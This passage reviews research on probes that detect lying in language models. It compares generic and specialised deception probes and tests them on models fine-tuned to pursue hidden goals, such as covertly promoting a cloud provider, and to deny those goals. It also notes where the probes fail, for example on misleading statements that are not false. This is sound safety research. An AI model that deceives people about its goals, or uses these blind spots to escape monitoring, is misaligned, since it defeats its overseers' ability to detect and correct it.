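Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture an intention to deceive, and that different deceptions involve different intentions. They recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception concern them and train a probe for each. To test this, they wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Across ten datasets, the generic probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is biased upwards because the probes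 were chosen by their scores on those same datasets.

A fairer test used newly generated examples of each kind. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three cases expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12. Specialisation helped, but the probes' names were an unreliable guide to what they detected. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, were hardly separate detectors, since their scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97.

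In one example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, but truthfully answers a question about a known software fault. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. The generic probe may have reacted to the model departing from its role, much as the earlier probes did in the compliance test.

### Accompaniments or several relations

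The probes may have failed because they learned things that merely accompany lying. Or "lying" may refer to several relations, in which case we shouldn't expect a single probe to fit them all.

Poor transfer between datasets can occur whether a probe has learned a relation or only words close to its cues. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that a linear probe scored 0.84 on lies a model was instructed to tell about itself, but 0.13 on false denials of knowing how to do something hazardous. Probes trained within each of the four datasets averaged 0.93, but they could have used other features that accompanied the lies in those datasets. The 0.13 is more informative, because a probe for an unrelated relation should score near 0.5. The probe could have learned to associate ordinary refusals with honesty, and a false denial of hazardous knowledge may resemble a refusal.

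Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies that came from fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuned models treated the user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. On lies from fine-tuning, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. AUROC was still 0.75 for both probes, so badly placed thresholds explain part of the drop. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 when a prompt told the model to keep the same secret. The relation between assertion and belief was apparently the same whether the secret came from a prompt or from fine-tuning, which suggests that the probe responds to something that accompanies prompted lies rather than to the relation itself.

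Such tests need evidence that the model believes something other than what it says, because fine-tuning can also train a model to deny something automatically. Cooney and colleagues kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, though they caution that this reasoning may not reflect the model's internal computation.

The best evidence for a general probe comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers. In most of the lies, the model contradicts something stated earlier or a well-known fact. They then tested the probes on models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When one model truthfully denied a goal and another falsely denied the same goal, a probe separated the denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and it could not have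 done so from their wording. Across eight such models, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. This much transfer would be surprising if every kind of lie needed its own probe.

But no single probe can satisfy every definition of lying, as one of these models shows. It had learned to promote a cloud provider to business customers and to behave normally with users of a free version. It denied having this goal to both groups, and a probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users does not "believe" it has the goal. This defines lying by what the active persona believes, whereas von Klinski and colleagues define it by the assistant's usual answer. The two definitions give opposite labels to a flat-earther's answers.

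*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Even a perfect detector of false statements would not flag these.

To test whether probes rely on features that merely accompany lying, researchers could train one on lies and honest answers that are equally obedient, equally probable and follow the same prompts. They would leave one kind of lie, such as false denials of knowledge, out of training and test the probe on it. If the probe succeeded, that would suggest earlier probes failed on that kind because they relied on accompanying features. If it failed, but a probe trained on equally balanced examples of that kind succeeded on new wordings, that would strengthen the case that different kinds of lie involve different relations.

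A more direct test of the second reading would give each transcript three labels, based on the facts, the model's usual answer and the belief of the role it is playing. These labels would need to disagree in many of the transcripts. One way to create such cases is to fine-tune a model to believe a false fact and then tell it to lie, so that it states the truth while believing it is false. A truth probe should rate that answer as true, and a lie probe should flag it. If a separate probe for each label could predict it on new topics and roles, the activations would contain information about several relations, and developers would have to choose which one to monitor.
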